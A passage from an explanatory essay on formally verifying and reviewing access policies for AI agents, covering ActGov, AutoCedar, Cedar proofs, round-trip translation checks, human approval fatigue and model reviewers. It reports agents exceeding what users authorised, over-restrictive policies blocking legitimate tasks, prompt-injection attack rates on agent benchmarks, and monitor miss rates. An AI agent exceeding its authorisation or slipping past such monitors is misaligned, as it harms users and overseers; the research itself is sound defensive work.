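A solution to any of these queries shows a gap or conflict in the policy, so it goes back to the model as a counterexample. ActGov deploys the update only when none of the queries has a solution. The engine then applies the rules without calling the solver, so the proof doesn't slow the agent down.

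In the main evaluation, where people also reviewed the rules, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against any of the four models. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, one or two of about 280 attacks succeeded against each model, compared with 10 to 31 without a defence. The proofs don't rule out these attacks, because a safety assertion could be missing or the model that fills in some of the facts could mislabel an argument's source.

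ActGov's results are weaker on task completion. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent and no attacks, ActGov reduced completion on AgentDyn from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues used the policy ActGov had developed for AgentDojo on AgentDyn, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. When they used the AgentDyn policy on AgentDojo, completion was 22.4%, compared with 75.5% under AgentDojo's own policy.

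ActGov's deployment rule can't prevent this over-restriction, because a policy that denies everything satisfies any assertion about what it must not allow. Floors like AutoCedar's would help, since the solver could then reject a policy that blocks a necessary action. But someone would have to know which actions an unfamiliar task needs. ActGov instead learns about over-restrictive rules from examples of legitimate tasks, and the examples from one benchmark evidently didn't cover the tasks in the other.

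### What a proof takes for granted

A proof is about a formula, so it applies to the real policy only if the formula translates the policy accurately. In AWS's access policies, an asterisk stands for any run of characters. The pattern "ab*bc" doesn't match the text "abc", which has only one "b", even though "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc". Zelkova's translation therefore excludes "abc" explicitly. Mismatches between a policy and its formula are easy to overlook. In one of the Zelkova paper's illustrations, the policy is about downloading exam files, but the formula for it is about listing a folder of grades.

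AWS has dealt with this problem more thoroughly for Cedar. Its developers used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the translation into formulas is correct. If the analysis finds that a property holds, it holds for every request, and any violation the analysis reports is real.

The running engine also has to behave like the engine in the proof. According to Hicks, in *Cedar*, the proofs about Cedar's engine concern a mathematical model of it, and the developers ran millions of automated tests to compare that model with the engine's code. These tests are much stronger than a few hundred tests of one policy, because every Cedar user benefits from the same work, but they don't prove that the code matches the model.

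Solvers are complicated programs and can have bugs too. Cedar Analysis reduces this risk because, as AWS explains, the solver constructs a mathematical proof when it finds that a property holds. A separate, simpler program can check that proof.

No solver can prove that the engine's input data is true. Suppose the shop's repaired policy forbids everyone from refunding their own order, and a manager buys something through the guest checkout. The order records don't list the manager as the owner, so the policy lets the manager refund the order. The proof is still valid because it covers only cases where the records identify the requester as the owner. VeriGuard and ActGov are more vulnerable to this problem because a language model supplies some of their input data.

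Finally, the policy language has to be simple enough for a solver to give an answer. No program can decide every question about every Python program, so a verifier for Python will sometimes fail to prove a property that is true. Cedar's designers restricted their language to avoid this. CNCF's *Cedar* describes the result as a balance that makes sound, complete and decidable analysis possible, where "decidable" means that some procedure always reaches an answer.

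AWS's older policy language is also decidable, but wildcards can make the analysis very slow. Two leading solvers failed to determine whether any text matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". No text does, because anything that matches the first pattern also matches the second. Amazon extended one of the solvers to handle such cases, but Zelkova still returns "unknown" if its solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't translate. A pipeline should treat "unknown" as a failed check, since the solver may have missed a counterexample.

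## Where does the target come from, and how far can it be trusted?

Before a solver can detect that a policy lets managers refund their own orders, somebody has to write the rule "nobody may refund their own order" as a formula. Few organisations employ anyone who can write such formulas, so a language model often writes both the formulas and the policy. If the model misreads the requirement, the solver may prove that the policy meets the wrong target.

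### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, an early version of their study of AWS policies, argue that this problem is hard to avoid. They describe two situations:

- The user has a complete formal specification. Existing tools can compile it into a policy with guarantees, so nobody needs a language model.
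- The user has requirements in ordinary language. A model is useful because it can interpret them, but there is often nothing precise to check its interpretation against.

They call this dilemma the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. Input that is precise enough for verification removes the main reason for using a model.

Their round-trip experiment tested how well models handle a precise specification. Models explained AWS policies and then rebuilt them from the explanations. Each model was told to include everything someone would need to rebuild the policy. Only 41 of the policies were originals, taken from AWS user forums, and the rest were altered copies.

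Grok 3 did best, with 94% of its rebuilt policies equivalent to the originals. Claude scored 36%, far below the other reasoning models. Models that don't reason step by step before answering scored between 15% and 46%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

The experiment also can't show where the meaning was lost. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers treat the explanations as complete specifications and attribute the errors to the rebuilding step. But if a model omitted a condition from its explanation, even a perfect rebuild would fail. They conclude that models should describe what formal tools have already established, as in their own tool PolicySummarizer, and shouldn't be the source of truth.

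### Is approving a specification easier than writing one?

The paradox is less strict than it sounds. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers themselves describe the two situations as opposite ends of a spectrum, and a lot of useful verification falls in between. The online shop, for example, can rule out self-refunds with a single formula about who owns the order, even if the rest of the requirements stay in English. The policy could still contain other mistakes.

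The argument also doesn't cover the case where a model drafts the specification and a person approves it. Approving a specification takes less technical skill than writing one. A shop manager who couldn't write a formula about ownership can still say whether a manager may refund their own order. If such answers are reliable, the model is useful and the solver has a specification to check the policy against.

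People can approve only the statements they are shown, so they may never consider a requirement that the model overlooked. They will also usually read a translation of the formula, which might itself be wrong. Approving a specification is therefore easier than writing one, but an approved specification may not be as good as one written by an expert who understands the organisation.

### How AutoCedar builds a target

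AutoCedar uses this division of labour to address the paradox. A model proposes small statements, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects them one at a time. A program then combines the approved statements into floors and ceilings, so the reviewer never has to judge the complete target. Finally, the model writes the policy.

For the musician's album app, the process has four steps:

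1. *Vocabulary.* The model proposes what the policy can refer to. In the published run, the vocabulary linked every track to its album, every album to a band, and every band to its members. A simpler vocabulary might have given users the role "band member", but then a member of any band could have downloaded the album.
2. *Structure.* The model works out which requests each sentence affects. Being in the band and being the producer are alternative ways to qualify for a download, while the embargo applies to both.
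3. *Conditions.* The model writes a short Cedar condition for each sentence. Cedar's tools reject conditions that can't be right, such as one that no request satisfies. The reviewer then compares a plain-English version with the original sentence.
4. *Combination.* A program calculates the floors and ceilings.

The second step has to deal with ambiguous sentences such as "The producer may also download any track". This could mean that the producer can download tracks without belonging to the band, or that anyone who downloads must be both a band member and the producer. The word "also" makes the first reading more natural, but the solver can't determine which one is intended.

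For downloads, the program produces two floors and a ceiling:

- floor 1 = the user is in the album's band, and the track is not under embargo
- floor 2 = the user is a producer, and the track is not under embargo
- ceiling = floor 1 or floor 2

The floors together make up L, and the ceiling gives U. Here L and U are equal, so the requirement L ⊆ P ⊆ U fixes the policy P's decision on every download.

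The model's first policy passed all seven checks: three floors, two ceilings and two checks for run-time errors. But floor 2 requires only that the user be a producer, so somebody who produced a different album could download this one, which is probably not what the musician wants. The solver found no fault because the target contained the same mistake.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues use this condition to show how a reviewer can correct a target. If the reviewer decides that only this album's producer should qualify, the system returns that one sentence to the model and adds the missing vocabulary. The other conditions stay approved, and the system checks the new policy against the whole revised target. Corrections are therefore easy to make, but someone still has to notice that one is needed.

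### When the requirements leave something out

The album requirements include a sentence that denies every request the other sentences don't describe. When a document has no such sentence, as is often the case, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say whether the list of allowed cases is complete.

The answer can matter a great deal. The shop's four requirements include two permissions (support staff may refund up to $200, and managers may refund any amount) and two prohibitions (no refunds of one's own order, and none after 90 days). If the list of permissions is complete, the ceiling equals the floors. If it isn't, the ceiling contains only the prohibitions. For an order less than 90 days old, the target would then require the following:

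| Refund | List is complete | List is not complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support staff, $150, someone else's order | Allow | Allow |
| Manager, $5,000, someone else's order | Allow | Allow |
| Support staff, $500, someone else's order | Deny | Either |
| Warehouse worker, $500, someone else's order | Deny | Either |
| Manager, $40, own order | Deny | Deny |

If the list of permitted refunds is wrongly treated as incomplete, a policy that lets warehouse workers refund any amount would pass every check. Anyone familiar with the shop's principle that junior employees shouldn't hand out large sums alone would know the list is meant to be complete. But a model reviewer works from the document, and "may refund up to $200" doesn't strictly forbid a $500 refund.

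The target also has no floors or ceilings for actions that the document never mentions, such as deleting orders. Cedar denies these actions by default, but if the generated policy let support staff delete orders, no check against the target would reject it.

### Tighten, loosen or expand

Once the target is fixed, Cedar's tools check each draft of the policy against it. A failed check produces a message that names the direction in which the model should change the draft, with a counterexample if there is one:

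- *Tighten.* The draft allows a request outside a ceiling. To demonstrate this, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the finished album policy. The solver returned a request in which a producer downloads a track under embargo.
- *Loosen.* The draft denies a request inside a floor. In a test on requirements for conference software, the first draft stopped reviewers from reading reviews that they had submitted themselves. The second draft passed all 79 checks.
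- *Expand.* The draft denies every request in a group of which it must allow at least one. There is no single request to add here, so the model has to find a suitable one.

The model can't change the target to make its policy pass. VeriGuard is weaker in this respect because its model may revise the constraints as well as the code.

When AutoCedar calculates the target itself, it doesn't strictly need the model at this stage. Each floor is already a valid permit rule that stays within the ceilings, so a program could meet the target by joining the floors into one policy. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the model because targets from elsewhere can include "at least one" requirements, which the floors alone may not satisfy.

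The first half of the paradox therefore holds. Once the target is complete, ordinary software can produce the policy, and the model's important contribution is helping to write the target. Joining the floors would also close the gap for unmentioned actions, because the resulting policy would have no rules about them. The model's version may still be easier to read, because it states the embargo once, while the joined floors repeat it.

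### What the AutoCedar tests measured

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues first tested whether models can satisfy a target someone else supplied. Their benchmark has 221 tasks, of which 79 are variations on official Cedar examples and 142 are hand-written. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both solved all 221, usually within a few attempts and for a few cents per task. This is a strong result for policy writing, but it doesn't show whether the targets were right.

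They then varied the information that GPT-5.5 received on 100 of the tasks:

| Information given to the model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements and vocabulary, one attempt | 85 |
| Vocabulary and target, one attempt | 84 |
| Cedar's own error messages, repeated attempts | 94 |
| AutoCedar's full messages, repeated attempts | 100 |

Seeing the target didn't help the model solve more tasks in one attempt. Most of the improvement came from letting it try again with error messages. The model solved the last six tasks with AutoCedar's own messages, which is modest evidence that these messages work better than Cedar's.

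A separate experiment tested the targets on the 200 cases with reference policies. GPT-6-Luna got about a third of these cases wrong when it wrote the policies directly. AutoCedar used the same model, and both methods received the correct vocabulary.

| | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished | 200 | 197 |
| Passed its own target | No target | 197 |
| Matched the reference policy | 132 | 178 |

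AutoCedar clearly did better, but 19 of the policies it proved correct against their targets were wrong by the reference standard. All 19 errors came from the targets. In 16 cases, a floor included requests that the reference policy denies. In two, a ceiling excluded requests that the reference policy allows. One case had both problems.

In 17 of the 19 cases, the target *required* the policy to allow something it should have denied. A solver enforces the target even where the target is wrong, so it would have rejected a correct policy and sent the model feedback to loosen it.

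Vatsa, Shome and colleagues call passing the target a strong indicator of correctness, but 178 of 197 is about 90%, and an error in one policy out of ten is a lot for a security rule. The error rate would probably be higher with real documents, because the test requirements, which a model wrote from structured specifications, were more explicit than real ones.

The evaluation also included no run in which people approved the statements. A small reader study found that people preferred AutoCedar's finished policies, but it didn't test whether they could catch a bad target. It is therefore unclear how many of the 19 mistakes human reviewers would have noticed.

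Some evidence comes from real requirements documents for course registration, conference management and health records. The researchers derived 316 requests, with expected answers, from another team's annotations. This time AutoCedar had to create the vocabulary. It could express 270 of the requests and decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 but decided only 109 of those correctly.

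AutoCedar scored 85% and direct generation 34%, counting as failures any requests that a system couldn't express. However, the requests came from rules that the annotators had found in the text, so this test can't reveal requirements that the documents omit.

### Translating the formula back into English

Other researchers check the translation itself, without a reference policy. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, start with a sentence and use a model for three translations:

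1. From the original sentence to a formula.
2. From that formula back to English.
3. From the new English sentence to a second formula.

A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model decides which translation went wrong and repairs it, for up to three rounds. The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law:

| Rules and model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair |
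| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% |

The repairs depend on the model's diagnosis, which can be unreliable. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to check the three translations in order and stop at the first fault, it identified the first translation as faulty in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. When it was instructed to consider all three together, those figures fell to 9% and 16%. When Claude did the diagnosis for GPT-5.2, equivalence after repair rose to 91% on traffic rules and 95% on wildlife rules.

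Equivalence is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the formula matches the original sentence. Suppose a model translates "support staff may refund up to $200" as "amount < 200", which wrongly excludes a refund of exactly $200. An accurate translation back into English would be "support staff may refund less than $200". Translating that sentence again gives "amount < 200", so the solver reports that the formulas are equivalent.

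The solver never compares anything with the original sentence. If the second and third translations are accurate, any first formula will pass, however badly it misrepresents the requirement. Amrollahi and colleagues recognise this limitation and give the example of a dropped condition that stays missing throughout. They call equivalence "necessary but not sufficient" for a faithful translation, but it isn't strictly necessary either, because a correct first formula can fail when a later translation is wrong.

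Their small human check illustrates both points. One of the researchers judged 25 of the first formulas without knowing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the original rule, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The formulas that passed were faithful more often, as they should be, but with so few rules the difference could easily be due to chance.

A larger automatic comparison gives somewhat better support. A separate language model compared each original rule with its translation back into English and flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory. After the diagnosis-guided repairs, it was 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to flag a rule that had failed the solver's check as one that had passed, though it still flagged about 16% of the rules that passed. These flags are noisy because the model is general-purpose and legal wording can mislead it.

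Passing the round trip may be a useful sign partly because difficult sentences cause trouble at every step. The rules that resisted repair often had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else. I therefore expect the method to work best for finding difficult requirements for people to read. The English version of the formula also helps with this, because a manager can compare "less than $200" with "up to $200" without reading logic.

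### Asking the model more than once

A round trip follows only one reading of a sentence, so it may miss others. Translating the same sentence several times can expose them. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this with 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine. A model translated each requirement five times, and a solver checked whether the five formulas were equivalent.

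The formulas disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements. One recurring cause was overlapping ranges. For example, one requirement covered flow rates from "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next covered "200 to 400 mL/min", and the solver found that the formulas disagreed at exactly 200. This is the same kind of boundary problem as the shop's $200 limit.

All 64 requirements also passed a round-trip check. Hall and Eiers don't make clear whether they ran it before or after clarifying the 12 ambiguous requirements. If they ran it before, the check missed all those ambiguities.

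To clarify a requirement, their system gives the conflicting cases to a model, which rewrites the sentence until all five translations agree. This worked for all 12. Agreement shows that the new wording is clear, but the model may have assigned the boundary to the wrong range, so the user still has to review the result.

AWS's coding tool Kiro lets the user choose more directly. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a system that groups a model's translations of a requirement by logical equivalence. If nearly all agree, the system accepts the majority reading. If they are scattered, it rejects the translation and the requirement needs rewording. If a few readings dominate, it asks the user to choose between the top two.

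In one example, the requirement is to "remove the record" when an owner deletes a property, and Kiro asks whether the record should disappear entirely or stay available for audits. Kiro can also describe a situation that the requirements allow or forbid and ask whether that is intended. A manager can answer these questions without knowing formal logic. Users can also let a language model answer for them, but that defeats much of the purpose because, according to the article, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

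Repeated translation can't detect a misreading that the model makes every time. The vocabulary can also hide an ambiguity. The shop's rule against refunds after 90 days doesn't specify whether the period starts when the customer orders or when the parcel arrives. If the vocabulary contains only the order date, every translation will use it, so the translations will all agree. The methods of Hall and Eiers and of Amrollahi and colleagues share this weakness because both give the model a fixed vocabulary.

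Kiro's developers regard unstated background knowledge as the main area for improvement. Everyone in a business may know that a refunded payment can't be refunded again, so nobody writes it down. Without that fact, the solver can report conflicts and gaps in situations that never arise. Kiro asks a model for such facts several times and keeps those that come up often enough. This is a reasonable way to collect common knowledge, but it won't supply a rule specific to one company.

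### Mutual entailment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the standard that the text and the policy should always give the same decision, which it calls mutual entailment. Nobody can check this directly, because a program can compute the policy's decision but someone has to interpret the text. All these methods are substitutes for that direct check.

The paper proposes three ways to make the problem more manageable. The first is to settle what the words refer to, such as which data counts as "sensitive" and which websites are "trusted". The second is to restrict how people write the text and the policy, so that an automatic judge makes fewer mistakes. The third is to develop translators with a known limit on how far the policy can differ from the text.

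AutoCedar makes progress on the first two. Its reviewer first approves the vocabulary and then compares one short condition at a time with its source. Nobody has achieved the third. AutoCedar's error rate of about 10% is an average over one set of artificial documents, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next policy.

An organisation could estimate its error rate by asking people to independently formalise a random sample of its requirements and comparing their versions with the model's. Some differences would be mistakes. Others would be like the 90-day rule, where both readings are reasonable and neither is correct until someone at the shop decides when the 90 days begin.

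## What does human review catch, and when does it fail?

A manager at the shop can decide when the 90 days begin, and may also know things that nobody wrote down. Suppose the shop recalled a faulty kettle last spring and promised every buyer a refund, however old the order. The 90-day rule would refuse refunds on orders older than 90 days. Those refusals would satisfy the written requirements, so tests and proofs based on those requirements would not catch the mistake.

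The manager also knows what the rules are for and what harm a mistake would do. For example, someone who knows that new night supervisors get manager accounts in their first week would want a limit on the rule "Managers may refund any amount", which looks harmless without that context.

A language model could also use facts about the organisation if somebody gave them to it, so a human reviewer's main advantage is already knowing them. That knowledge doesn't make people good at reading rules, which is what most approval steps require them to do.

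### How well do people read policies?

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested this with PolicySummarizer, their tool for describing which files and folders a policy gives access to. They recruited 41 unpaid volunteers, all graduate students or current or former software engineers, who rated their experience with AWS's access system at about 3 out of 5. Everyone did two tasks with the raw policy and then again with the tool.

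In the first task, participants audited a policy that contained several strict-looking statements as decoys and one broad statement that gave access to every storage bucket (AWS's name for a top-level container of files). They had to list everything the policy allowed and name something accessible outside the "reports" bucket.

In the second task, participants compared two policies and listed what the change had added and removed. The two looked different but were equivalent, so the right answer to both questions was "nothing".

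| Question | Correct with raw policy | Correct with summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the policy allow? | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| What is accessible outside the reports bucket? | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| What did the change add? | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| What did the change remove? | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 39% to 93% on the last question. That question measures false alarms, because the change contained no fault, and a reviewer who always answered "nothing" would have scored 100%. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the rise as better fault detection. False alarms matter because they waste time and colleagues may stop listening. But a program could have proved the two policies equivalent without a human reader, as Vatsa, Hall and Eiers acknowledge.

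The audit is better evidence about missed permissions. When shown the raw policy, 12 of the 41 people failed to give a correct example of access outside the reports bucket, although the policy allowed access to every bucket. The question hinted that such access existed, which reviewers of a routine change wouldn't be told. The summary's advantage on this question was small enough to be due to chance, but its advantage on the full list was unlikely to be.

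Some of the improvement could come from practice, since everyone saw the raw policies first. The researchers chose this order because the summary reveals the answers. To estimate the effect of practice, they assumed it explained the whole gain on the outside-access question, where wrong answers halved from 12 to 6. If practice had also halved the wrong answers to the other three questions, about 33, 29.5 and 28.5 people would have answered them correctly, but 41, 39 and 38 did. Practice may help more with some questions than others, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

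The audit took an average of 147 seconds with the raw policy and 108 with the summary. The change review took 186 seconds with the raw policy and 106 with the summary. Participants were also more confident about the change review when they had the summary (4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8), but this is an improvement only if the summary is accurate.

### How PolicySummarizer checks its summary

A language model writes PolicySummarizer's summaries, so the tool needs a way to catch the model's mistakes. It works in four steps:

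1. A program translates the policy into a formula and builds a finite-state automaton from it. This is a simple machine that reads a request as text and accepts it exactly when the policy allows it.
2. The program extracts a text pattern from the automaton. The pattern matches the names of all the resources, such as files, that the policy opens.
3. A language model rewrites the pattern in a shorter form.
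4. A program counts the names that each pattern matches, up to a fixed length, and calculates how far they overlap.

The measure of overlap is

similarity = names that both patterns match / names that at least one matches

If the exact pattern matches 100 names, and the model's shorter summary matches 98 of those and 2 others, the similarity is 98/102, or about 0.96. The score falls if the summary omits something the policy allows or adds something the policy denies. If the score is below a threshold the user sets, the tool discards the summary and shows the exact pattern.

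The exact pattern can be very hard to read. In one example, a musician's policy allows access to the MP3 files in one folder and the text files in another. The exact pattern for this policy has more than 4,000 characters, while the model's version fits on one line and has a similarity of 1.

The model's version matched the exact pattern perfectly for 497 of 546 AWS policies. For another 27, the two had almost nothing in common, even though the tool kept the best of five attempts. Someone who read only the model's summaries couldn't have identified those 27.

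A score just below 1 can also be misleading, because the measure ignores how important each name is. Suppose a policy opens a folder of public photos and one payroll file. A summary that left out the payroll file would score almost 1, because the photo folder could contain a huge number of names. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers recommend a threshold of 1 for high-stakes reviews. Even then, the check covers only names of up to 100 characters for AWS policies.

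The summaries also describe only which resources a policy gives access to, not who may use them or when. They wouldn't reveal that the shop's managers can refund their own orders, because that fault depends on who makes the request. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers think the method could be extended to cover people, actions and conditions.

### Preferring a policy and finding its faults

In the reader study of AutoCedar, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues showed 14 participants some requirements, a specific access request, and excerpts from two Cedar policies, one produced by AutoCedar and the other written directly by a model. The researchers hid which was which and shuffled the labels for each question. Participants chose the policy that handled the request better, or answered "tie" or "neither".

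Of the 98 answers, 82 favoured AutoCedar's policy, 8 favoured the other, and 8 were "tie" or "neither". The preference was stronger for a medical-records system (52 of 56 answers) than for a gradebook (30 of 42). Participants liked policies that stated a limit explicitly, such as which patients a representative may act for. They criticised broad permit rules and policies that lacked the data fields needed to enforce a limit.

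These are sensible reasons, but the study doesn't show how often readers find faults. A reader can correctly prefer the better of two faulty policies, or prefer an explicit limit that is in the wrong place. Someone approving a new policy usually has nothing to compare it with, and nobody has picked out the relevant excerpt for them. The 98 answers also came from only 14 people, so they are weaker evidence than 98 independent opinions.

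### Approval fatigue

Reviewers also have to keep paying attention. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues cite a survey by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-written code before it ships. A substantial share said AI-written code takes more effort to review than code written by people. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and didn't measure how many faults they find.

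Anthropic has better data from Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 commands are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 commands at random also approves 97%, but on average catches about one harmful command. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which commands were harmful.

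Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

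Anthropic tested its own product, and the result supports a feature it was launching. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so real users might do better. Part of the decline might be because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A user may reject a sound plan because they want a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often people catch errors. Still, it suggests that people engage more with an occasional decision about a whole job than with each of many commands. Approving a finished policy once is more like judging a plan, while approving twenty redrafts is more like answering permission prompts.

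Fatigue may also lead people to write bad policies themselves. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered everything run through Python or a similar program. Because such programs can do almost anything, users who wanted fewer prompts about harmless scripts had in effect allowed nearly every command.

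### Can a model review instead?

Anthropic's solution is to have a model review the agent's actions. In the experiment, this model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and it allowed only 6 that they had refused.

A reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so an evaluation should also count wrong refusals. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised.

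In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A policy reviewer has the same difficulty working out how much a short instruction was meant to authorise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

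In Anthropic's design, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision to approve an action. This would also suit policy review, where a model could compare a policy with its requirements without reading the explanation from the model that wrote it.

Models can also review descriptions of policies. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) presents LANTERN, which extracts access rules from an organisation's logs with a conventional algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes the rules in language meant for managers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores how well the description captures each rule. Across five sets of 3 to 29 rules, the average scores ranged from 90.0% to 99.8%. The lowest was for the smallest set, where Gemini had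 merged two overlapping rules into one.

The scores depend on Claude's judgment, and Kumar and colleagues don't report comparing it with human judgment. Claude also scored each rule separately by looking for it in the description. This can reveal that a rule is missing, but a description could still score well if it mentioned access that no rule grants. PolicySummarizer's measure is more reliable because it penalises additions as well as omissions.

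Proofs can support reviewers. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, an agent that runs into a restriction can propose a change to its policy, and the user has final approval. NVIDIA intends the results of OpenShell's prover as evidence for "human and AI reviewers". An organisation could go further and automatically approve any change that is proven to stay within the operator's limits. People would then see fewer requests, but they would have to review the limits very carefully, because nobody would look at most of the changes.

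### When two models miss the same fault

A model reviewer is useful only if it catches faults that the policy-writing model missed. Fonseca argues in *AeonBox* that a guardian model will probably fail in the same cases as the agent it guards, because they share training data. Fonseca gives no measurements of this, but other researchers have measured shared errors on simpler tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked their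 shared mistakes as correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same statements. They use "false agreement" for cases where both models accept a false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

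Suppose two model reviewers each approve 10% of faulty policies:

| Error rate of each reviewer | Correlation | Faulty policies that both approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In this example, switching to a different family helps a little, but halving the error rates helps much more.

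Their own results were similar. Using models from different families reduced false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Both methods used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, and the statements were simpler than policies, so the exact figures may not apply to policy review. They are still a reason to consider a reviewer model's accuracy before its family.

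Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to check a model without knowing the right answers, by asking it about two statements that can't both be true. For example, a team could ask a model reviewer whether the shop's requirements let a manager refund their own order, and separately whether they forbid it. A reviewer that answers yes to both has made a mistake, but one that consistently misreads the requirement will pass.

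Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated too. Possible causes include reading the instructions too literally and not knowing unstated conventions. The experiment couldn't separate these causes, but unstated conventions would be a particular problem for policies, because no model reviewer can find them in the documents.

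### The case against human auditing

Some researchers would rather leave people out of policy review. *Sapien* presents its results as evidence that models can provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies". It covers general-purpose agents, whose permissions should depend on the task. An agent should be able to send money when the user asks it to refund someone, but not when the user asks it to summarize their inbox. A fixed policy would have to allow payments in both cases or neither, so a model writes a new policy for each task.

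The model that writes Sapien's initial policy sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker can't influence it through a web page or an email. When the engine blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. Sapien's developers prefer this to asking the user, which they think shifts the burden of enforcement onto people.

Human auditing would also be slow. Participants in the PolicySummarizer study needed almost two and a half minutes to audit one raw policy, and many still got it wrong. By comparison, the shorter test tasks took 12 to 62 seconds on average without a policy, depending on the model.

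The developers tested the policies assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent. The policies blocked 93% to 95% of attacks on the short tasks and 62% to 85% on longer ones. With the policies in place, the agent completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 short tasks.

An auditor could have prevented some of the successful attacks. On the longer tasks, 16% of the successful attacks worked because the policy was looser than necessary. For example, some policies limited the agent to the right code repository but not to the right file. On the short tasks, one policy specified which payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. A user might well have noticed the omission if asked whether the payment could go to anybody.

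But more than 80% of the successful attacks on both sets of tasks depended on the meaning of a message or file, or on instructions from a source that the user had told the agent to follow. Someone reading the rules in advance could rarely have prevented those attacks.

Sapien's developers still see a role for people. A vague request produces a broad policy, so they suggest that a future version could ask the user to clarify. They also accept that making a large payment or deleting a repository may need human confirmation, because the request doesn't show how much risk the user is willing to take.

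Designs that require approval, such as AWS Greenlight, mostly handle longer-lasting policies. The shop's refund policy applies to every employee for months, so an hour of a manager's time covers thousands of decisions, and a missed mistake can repeat thousands of times. The requirements may also be older than the problem, whereas Sapien's user has just described the task. Human approval is therefore worthwhile for the refund policy even if it isn't for a one-minute task. An agent that proposes several changes a day to a long-lasting policy is a difficult case, because each change could do lasting damage but the user would soon be answering them like permission prompts.

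### What should reviewers be asked?

The evidence favours asking people about particular decisions and changes in access, and leaving the logic of the rules to programs. For the refund policy, a manager could answer questions like these:

- A manager bought something for $40 ten days ago. Should they be able to refund their own order?
- Should a member of support staff be able to refund exactly $200?
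- The new version allows refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and the old version didn't. Is that what you want?
- Has the shop ever given a refund, for a good reason, that this policy would refuse?

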